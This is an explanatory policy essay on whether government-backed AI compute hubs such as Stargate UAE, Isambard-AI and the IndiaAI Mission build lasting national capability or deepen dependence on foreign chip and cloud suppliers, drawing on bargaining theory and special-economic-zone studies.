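# Do state-built AI compute hubs create lasting national capability or dependence?

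## What state-built AI compute hubs are and what is in dispute

A state-built AI compute hub is a concentration of AI processors in one country, funded, owned, subsidised or specially licensed by a government. Some hubs are university supercomputers, and others are commercial campuses that will use as much electricity as a large city. Governments mostly justify them by citing sovereign AI, the aim of being able to run, adapt and govern AI under their own control. The idea has spread quickly. *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026), an index from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, covers more than 170 national projects, more than three-fifths of which disclose a foreign partner.

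People disagree about the role of these foreign partners. Local engineers and firms might learn skills from a hub that they use for decades. The country might also end up paying the power bill for machines that the partners supply, run and could switch off.

### Compute and the AI stack

Compute means the advanced chips, data centres and energy behind AI, roughly as Ereli (2026) defines it in *The Compute Hierarchy*. The chips are accelerators, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Training a model takes thousands of tightly linked chips, which run for weeks or months to adjust the model's parameters, or weights, until it predicts its training data well. Smaller clusters can run the finished model to answer requests, which is called inference. So a country can host a great deal of compute without anyone there training a model.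 Singh and Sengupta (2025) add in *Sovereign AI* that control gained in training can be lost afterwards, because the model needs updates and connections to outside services, which may involve a foreign supplier.

The industry measures hubs by the power a site can draw, in megawatts, because chips change every year or two and electricity is often the scarce input. An accelerator from the mid-2020s needs roughly one to two kilowatts, including its share of servers, networking and cooling, so a hundred megawatts can power about 50,000 to 100,000 of them.

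The AI stack is the set of layers an AI service depends on. An analyst at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists five: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. Splitting infrastructure into the data centre and the cloud software that runs on it gives six, a useful distinction because different companies often control them.

Energy is the bottom layer, and the one where many hosts have something of their own to offer. Chatham House, the London policy institute, sees cheap and reliable power as a new advantage for energy-rich middle powers.

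Almost no country can supply chips alone. American firms, above all Nvidia, design the leading accelerators, factories in Taiwan make them, South Korea supplies memory, and the Netherlands and Japan build the production equipment. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a joint report from the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, counts chip supply among the choke points that put a complete national AI stack out of reach for almost every country. Governments can also restrict the chip trade. American export controls on Nvidia chips delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, according to *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026).

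The data centre is the building with its servers, cooling and network. The operator is the company that runs the site day to day and can grant or refuse access, so who operates a data centre matters more here than who owns it. Tanner and colleagues describe a 2024 partnership between Microsoft and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, in which G42 kept ownership of the physical infrastructure while Microsoft took operational control.

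Cloud software divides the machines among users and determines who holds administrator rights. The software supplier's home country matters legally because the American CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities compel companies headquartered in the United States to hand over data they store abroad. Some governments respond by putting a local company in charge of foreign software. For example, S3NS, a French firm majority-owned by the defence group Thales, runs on Google's cloud technology.

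The next layer is models. A frontier model is one of the most capable available at a given time, and its developer usually keeps the weights private and sells access. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's permission, so a copy stored in the country keeps working whatever the developer later decides, as long as there are chips to run it. Meinhardt and colleagues found that companies building national-language models still rely heavily on American open-weight models. The top layer is applications, such as a hospital booking assistant or a tax office's document search. Tanner and colleagues think most countries can realistically exercise control at this layer, because the market is less concentrated and local language and law matter more.

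### Four types of hub

Isambard-AI is a public research supercomputer at the University of Bristol. The British government paid for it, the university runs it, and researchers apply for time on its more than 5,000 Nvidia chips. It is part of the AI Research Resource, Britain's programme of public compute for academics and smaller firms.

Stargate UAE is a state-linked campus where foreign companies can rent or reserve computing capacity for their own use. G42, whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, plans a one-gigawatt cluster inside a five-gigawatt site near Abu Dhabi, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. It will host OpenAI. The capital and energy are Emirati, while American firms supply the chips and models and operate the system. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) estimates that the full campus could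 use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand.

Much less than that exists so far. By December 2026 a G42 subsidiary had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and was starting to commission them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The plan for the rest may change. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that planners want smaller, dispersed sites after Iran named the campus as a target, though Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the change.

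The IndiaAI Mission, which the Indian government launched in 2024 with about $1.1 billion, is a subsidised access scheme. The state pays part of the hourly price of GPUs for Indian startups, researchers and public bodies. By early 2026 the scheme had 38,000 GPUs, all from American suppliers (Joshi 2026, *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, Carnegie Endowment). Using the conversion above, those chips would need roughly 40 to 75 megawatts.

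Britain's AI Growth Zones involve the least public spending on machines. The government designates areas, the first of them at Culham in Oxfordshire, where private developers get faster planning decisions and help with grid connections. The developers build and equip the data centres themselves. Britain's AI action plan, as Chatham House summarises it, distinguishes between compute that the state owns or allocates, compute that private companies own on British soil, and compute that foreign partners provide abroad. Isambard-AI falls into the first category and the Growth Zones into the second.

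The European Union plans hubs that mix these types, called "gigafactories". Each would hold around 100,000 advanced chips and be funded by public and private money. The EU opened the call for bids at the end of July 2026 and raised the number of sites to seven. It hopes for more than €10 billion of public funds, including matching money from member states, and perhaps another €20 billion from private investors, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) notes that firm commitments at that point came to about €1 billion and that the chips would still be American.

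### Three views of what hubs do

Governments and Nvidia hold that hubs build capability. Chatham House researchers who read the national strategies found governments giving overlapping reasons: security, economic growth, better public services, bargaining power with the United States and China, and AI that fits national languages and values. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Paris audience in 2023 that "every region and every country needs to build their sovereign AI." *Nvidia pitches national AI factories for governments* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company advises governments to treat AI as an economic and security priority, train a workforce, train models on local data, support domestic AI firms, and build locally owned "AI factories", Nvidia's term for data centres that train and run models. On this account, engineers and founders can do AI work at home, and a model on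 domestic servers is subject only to domestic law.

Nvidia's examples include a French ministry that it says cut document searches from two days to two minutes. This is evidence that the software is useful, but it doesn't show whether the ministry could keep it running without its suppliers. Nvidia also has a financial interest in promoting sovereign AI, which reportedly brings in about $30 billion, or 14 percent of its revenue.

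Meinhardt and colleagues, at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, surveyed what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell to governments as sovereignty and concluded that the offers often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence". A country that builds on Nvidia hardware would have to rewrite large amounts of code to move to a rival. A country that takes OpenAI's models can adapt them but cannot inspect or modify the underlying system. Because the strongest rivals are also American, switching to one of them would leave a country just as exposed to Washington. They acknowledge that most of the offers keep data in the country, and that many have given local developers their first real access to GPUs. Because they relied on public announcements, their evidence shows what companies promise but not what countries have learned from the projects.

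Researchers at Brookings and Carnegie hold that countries can manage dependence but cannot end it. Tanner and colleagues call this policy "managed interdependence" and want governments to assess each layer of the stack. For each layer, governments would consider whether losing it would stop everything else, whether policy could improve the country's position within three to five years, whether real alternative suppliers exist and, if not, whether contracts, diversification or technical design could limit the damage. Joshi gives the example of an agreement under which G42 and the American chipmaker Cerebras will set up a supercomputer in India with Emirati money, American chips and Indian data rules. The Stanford researchers give similar advice, so their disagreement with this view is mostly over how much bargaining power a dependent country has.

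Singh and Sengupta put the idea of managed dependence into a formula. A planner chooses a degree of openness to foreign partners, O, between 0 (complete closure) and 1. Openness brings benefits g·ln(1 + kO), which grow ever more slowly, and an exposure cost pO, which grows steadily. If α is the weight on sovereignty and λ the sensitivity to risk, the planner does best where marginal benefit equals marginal cost:

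(1 − α) · gk / (1 + kO) = λp, which gives O = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k.

For intermediate values, the best O lies between the extremes. If the penalty for exposure is high enough, the best O is zero, so the model allows for complete closure. The model's main weakness is that sovereignty depends only on domestic spending, and openness has no effect on it. This leaves out the point on which Nvidia and the Stanford authors disagree, which is whether foreign partners build up or erode a host's own abilities.

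### Four tests

Four tests help to decide between these views, and a hub can pass one while failing another.

Domestic expertise is the plainest form of lasting capability. A hub has built it if, after some years, local people and firms can do things they could not do before, such as run a large cluster or train a model, and the hub is the reason they can.

Another test of durable capability is what a country could still do with its own people and firms if its foreign partners left, by choice or under orders. The answer depends on the layer. Chips already in the racks can work for years after the last delivery, while a cloud service that a foreign company administers from abroad could stop in an afternoon. Analysts at CNAS (2026) wrote in February that many countries are hedging against the possibility that Washington will restrict access. Companies also leave for reasons of their own, as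 OpenAI did when it shelved its Stargate project in Britain.

A host country's say over safety rules depends on host leverage, its power to obtain concessions from those who use or supply the compute on its territory. The host controls land, permits and electricity, and could in principle ask for something in return, such as early access to models for its own testers or prompt reports of accidents. A concession would be evidence of leverage if the company or supplier's government would otherwise have refused it.

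The last test is how a hub affects concentration. According to CSET, the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI compute and China 15 percent. A hub can move chips to a new country while the same few companies still make them, run them and supply their workloads, which leaves the market almost as concentrated as before.

### Why the evidence comes from zones and parks

No long-run results exist yet for any of these hubs. The Indian scheme dates from 2024, Isambard-AI opened in 2025, commissioning of the Abu Dhabi buildings is just beginning, and the gigafactories are at the bidding stage. Skills and supplier networks take a decade or more to form. But economists have spent years studying similar older policies, in which a government favours a particular place, outside firms move in, and officials hope local firms will learn from them. The main examples are special economic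 zones, science parks and industrial clusters. The comparison is imperfect, mainly because a data centre employs few people for its cost.

Most of the better studies use difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in places a policy reached with the change in places it did not. Suppose a government spends $18 million on a hub in one district, then counts technology jobs there, in a similar district far away, and in the district next door.

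| District | Jobs before | Jobs after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the hub | 1,000 | 1,500 | +500 |
| Similar, far away | 1,000 | 1,200 | +200 |
| Next door | 1,000 | 1,080 | +80 |

A minister would announce 500 jobs at $36,000 each. But the distant district gained 200 jobs with no hub, so the difference-in-differences estimate is 500 − 200 = 300 jobs, at $60,000 each. This assumes that the two districts would have gained the same number of jobs without the policy. If officials chose the hub's district because it was already booming, the estimate is too high, so careful researchers check that the two districts had similar job gains in earlier years.

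Additionality is the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the policy. In this example, the hub's district gained 500 jobs but would have gained 200 anyway, so the policy added 300 there. Displacement is activity that a subsidised site draws from elsewhere rather than creates. The district next door would also have gained 200 jobs but gained only 80, because 120 moved to the hub. Nationally, the policy therefore created 300 − 120 = 180 jobs, at a cost of $100,000 each.

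The choice of comparison can also badly distort the estimate. A researcher who compared the hub with its neighbour would get 500 − 80 = 420, counting the stolen jobs twice. Spillovers, the gains that reach firms outside the project, would cause the opposite error. If the hub's engineers had taught the neighbour's firms something useful, the neighbour would have grown faster and the hub's effect would look smaller than it was.

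Even the most careful of these figures is only a count of jobs. All 180 could be held by a foreign tenant's staff and disappear if the tenant left, so a study of this kind can provide some evidence about domestic expertise but almost none about control after a partner leaves.

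## Theory: how a hub could teach a country or tie it down

Economists have worked out how skills spread from an employer to the people and firms around it, and why they sometimes don't. Political scientists have studied how power shifts between a government and the foreign companies it relies on. The two literatures can support different conclusions about the same hub, because a country might train hundreds of good engineers there and still have to accept whatever terms its chip supplier offers.

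### How skills could spread

Employers who need the same rare skill gain from being near one another. Engineers take less risk by specialising when other jobs are close by, and companies can hire people other employers have trained. Kline and Moretti (2013), in *People, Places and Public Policy*, trace the idea to the Victorian economist Alfred Marshall, who thought knowledge of good methods was "in the air" of industrial districts. A hub could start such a labour market, since it needs people who can keep thousands of chips working on one job for weeks. But if it is the only such employer in the country, nobody else benefits from what its engineers know.

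People who leave a hub also take knowledge with them. An engineer who has spent three years finding out why training runs crash can use that experience at a bank or to found a company. This helps the country only if the engineer stays there. Kline and Moretti cite evidence that American states that spend more on public universities often lose graduates to other states, and a small country whose engineers can find work in California has the same problem.

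A hub can also build local skills through what it buys. Local contractors may lay the foundations, install the cooling and maintain the generators, and a demanding customer can push them to a standard that wins them other contracts. But these skills mostly concern buildings and electricity, because the chips, the largest expense, nearly always come from abroad.

Another channel is demand from an anchor customer, a buyer large and steady enough for a young firm to plan around. If a health ministry commits to buying transcription software in the national language, a domestic company can hire engineers before it has any other clients. The software order pays for the learning, but the ministry could place it with a company that rents computing power abroad. The hub therefore adds something only if the data has to stay in the country or local capacity is cheaper.

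Of the ways a hub could teach a country, cheaper access for researchers depends least on who built the hub or where its parts came from. A doctoral student who trains a mid-sized model and sees runs fail learns things that a course can't teach. Even a campus for foreign tenants can offer this experience. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement of its Stargate project in Norway, which promised Norwegian startups and scientists priority access and offered surplus capacity to users across northern Europe. How much users learn depends on how many hours of computing they get and what they pay.

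### Absorptive capacity

These channels work only if recipients can use what reaches them. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) introduced the term absorptive capacity for a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows.

The argument starts with individuals. People remember new things by connecting them to old ones, so students who already knew Pascal learned the programming language LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP. Brief exposure does little, and a skill carries over poorly to the next problem if practice stops before the skill is reliable. In a company, one expert who follows outside research cannot help colleagues who lack the background to understand it. This is why firms that do their own research are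 better at using other people's.

Cohen and Levinthal tested their predictions on companies' research spending, so applying the idea to a whole country is an extension. They did, however, point to Japan as a country that had drawn heavily on outside knowledge. If the extension holds, a country with few machine-learning researchers will probably learn little from a giant campus and should pay for courses and modest clusters first. But they also argued that a firm that neglects a field early may be unable to enter it later, so a government has reason not to wait. Both points can be right, because a few hundred chips in universities would give a beginner country most of the early practice it can use, at a small fraction of the cost of a campus.

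### Linkages and enclaves

The development economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1958 that a poor country that could not afford to build every industry should start with those that have strong linkages to the rest of the economy, according to a summary on the blog Developing Economics (2019). Backward linkages connect an industry to its suppliers, and forward linkages connect it to the firms that use its output. Steel has both, since mills buy coal and ore and sell to shipyards and carmakers.

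An enclave is an industry with hardly any such ties. The usual example is a foreign-owned mine that imports its machinery, employs few local people and ships the ore away. *Where have all the Linkages Gone?* studies Ghana, which had both enclave and peasant export industries. It also counts fiscal linkages, meaning the taxes and royalties that a government can spend elsewhere. Money alone may not be enough to build other industries. *Linkages and Leakages*, on industrialisation in an enclave economy, starts by observing that poor countries have struggled to industrialise from commodity exports even when those exports earned plenty of foreign currency.

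A hub becomes an enclave, with little connection to the local economy, if it imports its chips, a foreign company operates it from abroad, and foreign tenants use all the capacity. Even then, the government could tax it and spend the money on universities, unless it gave up the taxes to attract the hub. Compute has an advantage over ore because hospitals, banks, laboratories and game studios can all use it locally. Its forward linkages could therefore be unusually wide, but that depends on how much capacity domestic users get.

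### When a subsidy raises national output

Even if the channels work and firms near the hub become more productive, displacement can leave the country as a whole no richer. Kline and Moretti study this with a model in which a place's productivity, X, depends on how densely people work there:

ln X = g(N / R)

Here N is the number of workers and R is the area. The crucial quantity is the elasticity, the percentage by which productivity rises when density rises by 1 percent.

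Suppose the elasticity of productivity with respect to worker density is 0.2, and each worker produces $100,000 a year. Two regions have equal area, but region A has 1,000 workers and region B has 10,000. A subsidy moves 100 workers from B to A. Density in A rises by 10 percent and productivity by about 2 percent, or $2 million on an output of $100 million. Density in B falls by 1 percent and productivity by about 0.2 percent, or $2 million on an output of $1 billion. The gain and the loss cancel, and taxpayers have paid for the move. This result requires the elasticity to be the same in both regions, and Kline and Moretti found it very close to constant in American manufacturing between 1970 and 2000.

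They add that other industries and periods might differ. A subsidy can raise national output if the elasticity is higher in the place that gains. It can also do so by correcting some other failure, such as by providing a public good that companies would not supply or offsetting a bad regulation. Britain's AI Growth Zones rest on this second argument, as did the enterprise zones of the 1980s, which officials meant to relieve firms of the tax and regulatory burdens of building in cities.

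The most ambitious case for a hub is the "big push". If density raises productivity enough, two identical regions can end up very different, one crowded and productive and the other not, and a large temporary subsidy can move a region permanently into the better state. A government that believes this can defend a hub that loses money for ten years. Kline and Moretti caution that officials rarely know enough about how density affects productivity to design such a push, and that the evidence for tipping points is inconclusive. The populations of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, for instance, returned fairly quickly to their earlier trends after the atomic bombings.

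If a hub attracts engineers and companies from abroad, the host country gains and another country loses, so the governments now bidding cannot all gain this way at once. If it takes scarce engineers and electricity from domestic firms, the host bears the loss. In either case, landowners may take much of the benefit. In the standard model with fully mobile workers and a fixed stock of housing, the whole subsidy ends up in rents, and owners of sites with grid connections are well placed to capture hub subsidies in the same way.

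### Bargaining power over time

The best-known theory of how governments and foreign investors bargain is the obsolescing bargain, which Raymond Vernon set out in 1971. As Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) explain in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, a company can go anywhere before it invests, so the host government has to offer good terms. Once the company has sunk a mine shaft, for example, it cannot take the shaft away. Officials also see how profitable the mine is, and local people learn to run it. The government can then raise taxes, demand a share or take over the whole mine, as many did in the nationalisations of the early 1970s.

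This theory, which implies that hosts should welcome foreign capital and wait, has worked much better for mines than for factories. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries and found that manufacturers did not inherently lose bargaining power to the host over time. The likely reason, given by Eden and colleagues, is that a host remains dependent on a company that keeps bringing new technology. Mexico's government had the most bargaining power when foreign carmakers wanted to enter its market, and less once they had become part of the economy.

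Farrell and Newman (2019) describe how a state can have power over a host country without owning anything there. Networks tend to centralise, because newcomers join the nodes that already have the most connections. A state with legal authority over a central node can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect). They call the use of either "weaponized interdependence", which Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

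To use its authority over a node, a state also needs domestic institutions that let it give the order. In Farrell and Newman's account, the United States and its allies could both monitor banks' payment messages and exclude countries from the payment system. Over the internet, the United States could collect information but lacked the legal means to cut other states off. For AI, export-control law provides those means. It has long covered chips, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department applied it to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

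Chip controls work mainly at the point of sale. But *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Yi, Nie and colleagues, 2025), which examined 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, points out that American operators give Washington leverage over chips already installed abroad.

A host can threaten to withhold land and electricity, but this usually gives it little leverage because a developer refused in one country can build in another. Farrell and Newman exempt commodities with many suppliers from their theory, and land and electricity usually fall into that group. A host has real leverage only while it can offer electricity sooner than its rivals. Liberal scholars such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye would add that dependence is mutual and that networks become more balanced as new centres grow. Farrell and Newman reply that important networks have become more lopsided, although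 they accept that this could change in the longer term, and Farrell's *The Weaponized World Economy*, in Foreign Affairs, describes other powers gaining chokepoints of their own. For a host, the practical issue is whether a good alternative to American chips appears before its next large order.

### How far the comparison with oil holds

Yew and colleagues, a team of computer scientists and a historian, compare sovereign AI with Middle Eastern governments' struggle to control their oil. In the early twentieth century, Western companies signed concession agreements that gave them exclusive rights to oil land, and they called the arrangement a partnership, much as Nvidia does now. In Iran, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company calculated the government's royalties with formulas so technical that some questions were kept out of discussion. New contracts in the 1970s increased producing countries' formal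 ownership, but officials who could not see how a company operated had little real authority over it.

The most useful parallel is training in the oil industry. British oil companies ran schools for local workers to raise productivity rather than to produce people who could run an oil business. Workers in the Middle East mostly learned to operate particular suppliers' machines while the engineering and research stayed abroad, so countries still needed foreign experts after they nationalised their oil industries. Yew and colleagues see the same risk in AI courses taught by vendors. Nvidia has trained over 100,000 developers in India. Its NeMo tools for building models are open source, but using them in a commercial service requires a licence that starts at $4,500 per GPU per year. Developers who know only those tools tie their employers to Nvidia.

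The comparison with oil is weaker on what each side wants. Oil companies came for something the host had, as Yew and colleagues acknowledge, while AI companies come to sell. A ministry that buys a cluster is an ordinary customer, but a Gulf state that offers foreign tenants scarce electricity is closer to an oil exporter.

The comparison with oil fails most clearly over time. Oil stays in the ground until somebody pumps it, so a government that took over an oilfield in the 1970s could go on selling the oil for decades, hiring foreign engineers where it had to. A government that took over a data centre would own chips that lose most of their commercial value within several years, and the supplier would be unlikely to send more. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading-edge AI multiplies by two to three and a half each year. Even the lower rate, if it lasted five years, would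 multiply the cost by 32, so a cluster that could train a frontier model today would soon be far too small. The seized chips could still run open-weight models for years. Woodward and Rogoyski think smaller states can gain control over running models but cannot train models at the frontier.

### An illustrative hub

The numbers in this example are invented but roughly realistic. A country builds a 100-megawatt hub for $4 billion. Chips, with their servers and networking, take 60 percent, or $2.4 billion, which buys 60,000 accelerators at $40,000 each. The building, cooling and power equipment take the other $1.6 billion. The chips last five years and everything else lasts twenty. The hub has 150 permanent staff and leases 70 percent of its capacity to foreign tenants.

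The chips depreciate by $2.4 billion / 5 = $480 million a year and the rest of the hub by $1.6 billion / 20 = $80 million, for a total of $560 million a year. Capital per permanent job is $4 billion / 150, or about $27 million. If each employee costs $100,000 a year, the payroll is $15 million, less than 3 percent of total annual depreciation. With three times the staff, it would still be only about 8 percent. Domestic users get 18,000 chips, more than three times as many as Isambard-AI has, so research access could matter far more here than jobs.

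Bargaining power depends on who paid.

| | Start of year 1 | Start of year 6, before new chips |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the chips | $2.4 billion | $0 |
| Value of building and power equipment | $1.6 billion | $1.2 billion |
| If a foreign investor owns the hub: capital the host could tax or seize | $4.0 billion | $1.2 billion |
| If the state owns the hub: new chips it must buy to restore the hub | $0 | $2.4 billion |

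With a foreign owner, Vernon's logic applies at first. The investor has $4 billion in the country and cannot easily remove the building, so the host can press for concessions. But the capital at risk shrinks each year, and by year six the investor can threaten not to re-equip the site. If it re-equips, the capital at risk jumps back to $3.6 billion and the host regains some leverage. The host's leverage therefore rises and falls with each generation of chips and is lowest just before a purchase.

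State ownership reverses the bargaining positions in Vernon's theory, because the host has sunk the capital, while the supplier is paid on the first day and has nothing in the country to lose. In year six the government has a $1.2 billion shell that is of little use without a new order, most likely from the same company and with the same foreign government's permission. Foreign tenants also have leverage over the state. They cover 70 percent of the $560 million annual depreciation, or $392 million, and if they leave, the state has to pay that itself or find other customers. Long leases with exit penalties would reduce this risk, and the best time to ask for them is before construction.

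These results depend heavily on how long the chips stay useful. If they last eight years, depreciation falls to $300 million a year, the chips are still worth $900 million at the start of year six, and the government has three more years to look for another supplier.

### How hubs differ from factory zones

Hubs differ from zones full of factories in ways that matter for each theory.

| | Factory zone | Compute hub | Consequence |
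|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent jobs | Many for the money | Few for the money | Less learning through people who change jobs |
| Local inputs | Often parts, packaging and services | Mostly construction, cooling and power | Fewer chances for suppliers to learn the core technology |
| Life of the main equipment | Often a decade or more | About five years | The supplier regains bargaining power with each order |
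| Control from abroad | The owner can stop orders, but the machines still work | A foreign operator may be able to lock users out remotely | Location gives the host less control |
| Use of the output at home | Often little, since many zones export | Any sector or laboratory could use it | Wider forward linkages, if domestic users get capacity |
| What it takes from other firms | Mainly workers and orders | Mainly electricity and a few specialists | Displacement may appear in power prices and delayed grid connections rather than job counts |

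So estimates from factory zones probably overstate what a hub will teach through jobs and suppliers. They are a poor guide to what it will teach through research access, for which public supercomputers are a closer comparison.

### What each view predicts

If hubs build capability, engineers should be leaving them for domestic companies within about five years, and local staff should be doing work that the foreign operator did at the start. Domestic users should use a growing share of the hubs' capacity. These changes should be larger than in similar countries that rented compute abroad, because AI skills are growing almost everywhere.

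If hubs deepen dependence, foreign tenants will keep most of the capacity, and local engineers will know one vendor's tools and struggle with anyone else's. Much of the domestic work would stop if the operator left. The strongest evidence would be the same supplier winning the replacement order around year six, with the supplier's government attaching new conditions.

If governments can manage dependence, results should vary more with the terms of the contracts than with the size of the hub. When a partner leaves, countries that reserved capacity for domestic users, secured the right to take over operations and kept a second supplier available should lose some months of service, while countries that spent as much without those terms should lose the service altogether. Evidence that these terms made no difference because a foreign government's order overrode them would count heavily against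 this view.

Some popular measures cannot distinguish the three views. A hub that teaches and a hub that only houses foreign tenants can have the same number of chips, and 100,000 course certificates are consistent with either the first view or the second. Yew and colleagues suggest borrowing from the supplier score used by Aramco, now Saudi Arabia's national oil company, which counts training for Saudis, research done in the kingdom and salaries paid to Saudis. They would also distinguish skills that work with any vendor's tools from skills that work with only one vendor's.

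## Special economic zones: quasi-experimental studies

The older policy most like a compute hub is the special economic zone. *Do China's Special Economic Zones Increase Incentives to Invest in R&D?* (Hussinger and Palladini, 2025) quotes a common definition of a zone as "any special district with favourable fiscal or institutional treatment". According to *Place-Based Policies, Creation, and Agglomeration Economies* (Lu, Wang and Zhu, 2019), favoured firms in China's zones paid income tax of 15 to 24 percent when the normal rate was 33 percent. They also got discounted land, easier bank loans and duty-free imports of machinery for making exports. The World Bank counted about 3,000 zones in 135 countries in 2008, and China alone had 2,543 by 2018.

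Much of the best evidence comes from China, because the government opened its zones in waves over three decades. This allows quasi-experiments, in which researchers use a policy's timing and boundaries in place of random assignment.

Officials who call a zone a success may mean that firms inside it invest and hire more, that firms and workers nearby gain, or that domestic firms learn technology they could not use before. Most studies measure activity inside the zones, and several also measure gains nearby. None directly measures what domestic firms learned, although that matters most for lasting capability.

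### The selection problem

Governments tend to put zones where they expect growth, so simply comparing places with and without zones would overstate the zones' effect. China's central government chose the early sites for their location, industry and skilled workers. The 14 coastal cities it allowed to open zones in 1984 produced more than a fifth of the country's industrial output in 1985. Even in 2006, when hundreds of zones opened across the country, the typical county that got one already had about 2.3 times the GDP of a county that didn't, and almost four times as many manufacturing firms.

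The bias can also be in the opposite direction if officials choose poor places to reduce inequality, or choose places for reasons unrelated to industry. Chinese mayors serve eight years at most, and land sales bring in money faster than taxes on firms. IGC's *The birth of edge cities in China*, a summary of research on industrial parks, says mayors therefore tended to put parks where homes and shops would sell well rather than where factories would be most productive. MIT Sustainable Urbanization Lab's *New Cities as Economic Engine* reports that parks brought less growth when political connections had mainly decided their location.

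Difference-in-differences removes the effect of a fixed advantage such as a port, but not the effect of faster growth that would have happened anyway. The main studies therefore use different methods to find a fair comparison.

Wang (2013), in *The economic impact of Special Economic Zones*, compared municipalities that got zones early with municipalities that got them in later waves. Since the government eventually chose both groups, they should resemble each other more than they resemble municipalities it never chose. But the early group had better roads, ports, telecommunications and banks, and might have grown faster even without zones.

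*Economic Reforms and Industrial Policy in a Panel of Chinese Cities* (Alder, Shao and Zilibotti, 2013; journal version 2016) followed 276 cities from 1988 to 2010 and compared cities in the same province. It repeated the analysis for inland provinces only, where the government had given zones largely to provincial capitals. That rule did not depend on growth forecasts, though capitals may have grown faster for other reasons. The study also found no sign that cities had begun to pull ahead in the years just before they got a zone.

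Lu and colleagues used much finer data. They matched the boundaries of provincial zones opened in 2006 to the 2004 and 2008 censuses of every manufacturing firm in China, which covered 3.1 million firms. They compared 3,963 villages inside zones with about 56,000 other villages in the same counties. They also compared firms on either side of a zone's boundary, within a kilometre of it. These firms share a port, a labour market and a local economy, but only those inside the zone get the tax break.

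This boundary comparison is especially prone to counting displaced activity twice, because firms can move short distances most easily. Lu and colleagues checked for this in their village comparison by dropping ordinary villages within 2 kilometres of a zone village, then within 4, and so on up to 20. The estimates barely changed. Hussinger and Palladini dealt with the problem by comparing firms inside zones with firms five to seven kilometres away.

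### Activity inside the zones

The Chinese studies that use these comparisons find that zones attract investment. A later summary, *Do Place-Based Policies Work?* (Wang 2019), reports that foreign investment per head rose 112 percent in municipalities that opened a zone. Domestic investment did not fall in response.

Alder and colleagues found that a zone approved by the central government raised a city's GDP by about 12 percent on average over the period studied, and by about 20 percent in the long run. The gain built up for about ten years, after which the city's economy stayed larger than it would have been without the zone but no longer grew faster. Most of the gain came from more physical capital. Because local officials might have exaggerated their GDP, Alder and colleagues repeated the analysis with satellite measurements of light at night, and the effect remained.

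Lu and colleagues measured the 2006 zones at three scales. Their figures, in percent, show the change in places with zones minus the change in comparison places. The productivity figures are for one year after the zones opened, and the rest are for two years.

| | Zone villages against other villages in the same county | Inside against outside, within 1 km of the boundary | Counties with a zone against counties without |
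|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 58 | 63 | 13 |
| Employment | 35 | 50 | 16 |
| Output | 49 | 60 | 17 |
| Number of firms | 29 | 27 | 12 |
| Productivity | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Wages | 2.9 | 3.9 | 4.7 |

Lu and colleagues read these changes in logarithms as percentages, which understates large increases. Capital in zone villages rose by about 78 percent, not 58. The effects on whole counties are smaller because most villages lie outside the zone. If zone villages had only taken activity from the rest of their county, the county effects would be near zero. They are well above zero, so displacement within counties cannot explain the gains.

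Some of the gains in capital, employment and output might reflect activity displaced from farther away. New firms opening and old ones closing account for more than 80 percent of these gains, while firms already there hardly changed. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that some investors would have opened the same factory in another region without the zone.

They also estimated that between 2006 and 2008 the programme added about $22.6 billion to profits and wages, while the government gave up about $7 billion in tax, for a net gain of $15.6 billion. This is probably too high, because it leaves out the cost of discounted land, cheap loans and new roads, and counts the profits of foreign owners and the whole wage of workers who moved from jobs in other counties. Just over half the benefit was wages, and a compute hub, with its tiny payroll, would produce little of that.

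*Competing for Foreign Direct Investment* (Wu and Burge, 2017) reports less favourable results. It studied whole provinces from 1999 to 2012 and found no evidence that industrial development zones raised employment linked to foreign investment, although trade zones may have done so. The study relies on past values of the data rather than on a comparison group chosen to deal with selection, so it is weaker evidence about cause. But a firm moving between two cities in the same province leaves the provincial total unchanged, so some of the local gains could disappear at that scale.

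Alder and colleagues found no significant effect when they pooled central-government zones with provincial ones. Lu and colleagues report that the published version of that study found no significant effect of provincial zones on a city's GDP. Their own study found large effects from provincial zones over two years, but it measured villages and counties rather than cities. A provincial zone may therefore have a large effect on its own district but little effect on the city as a whole.

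Results from other countries depend on what the policy paid for and how easily firms could move. Lu and colleagues summarise several of these studies:

- In India, Chaurey (2017) studied tax incentives tied to location. Employment, output, capital and the number of firms all rose considerably, existing firms grew as well as new ones, and there was no evidence that firms had relocated from untreated areas.
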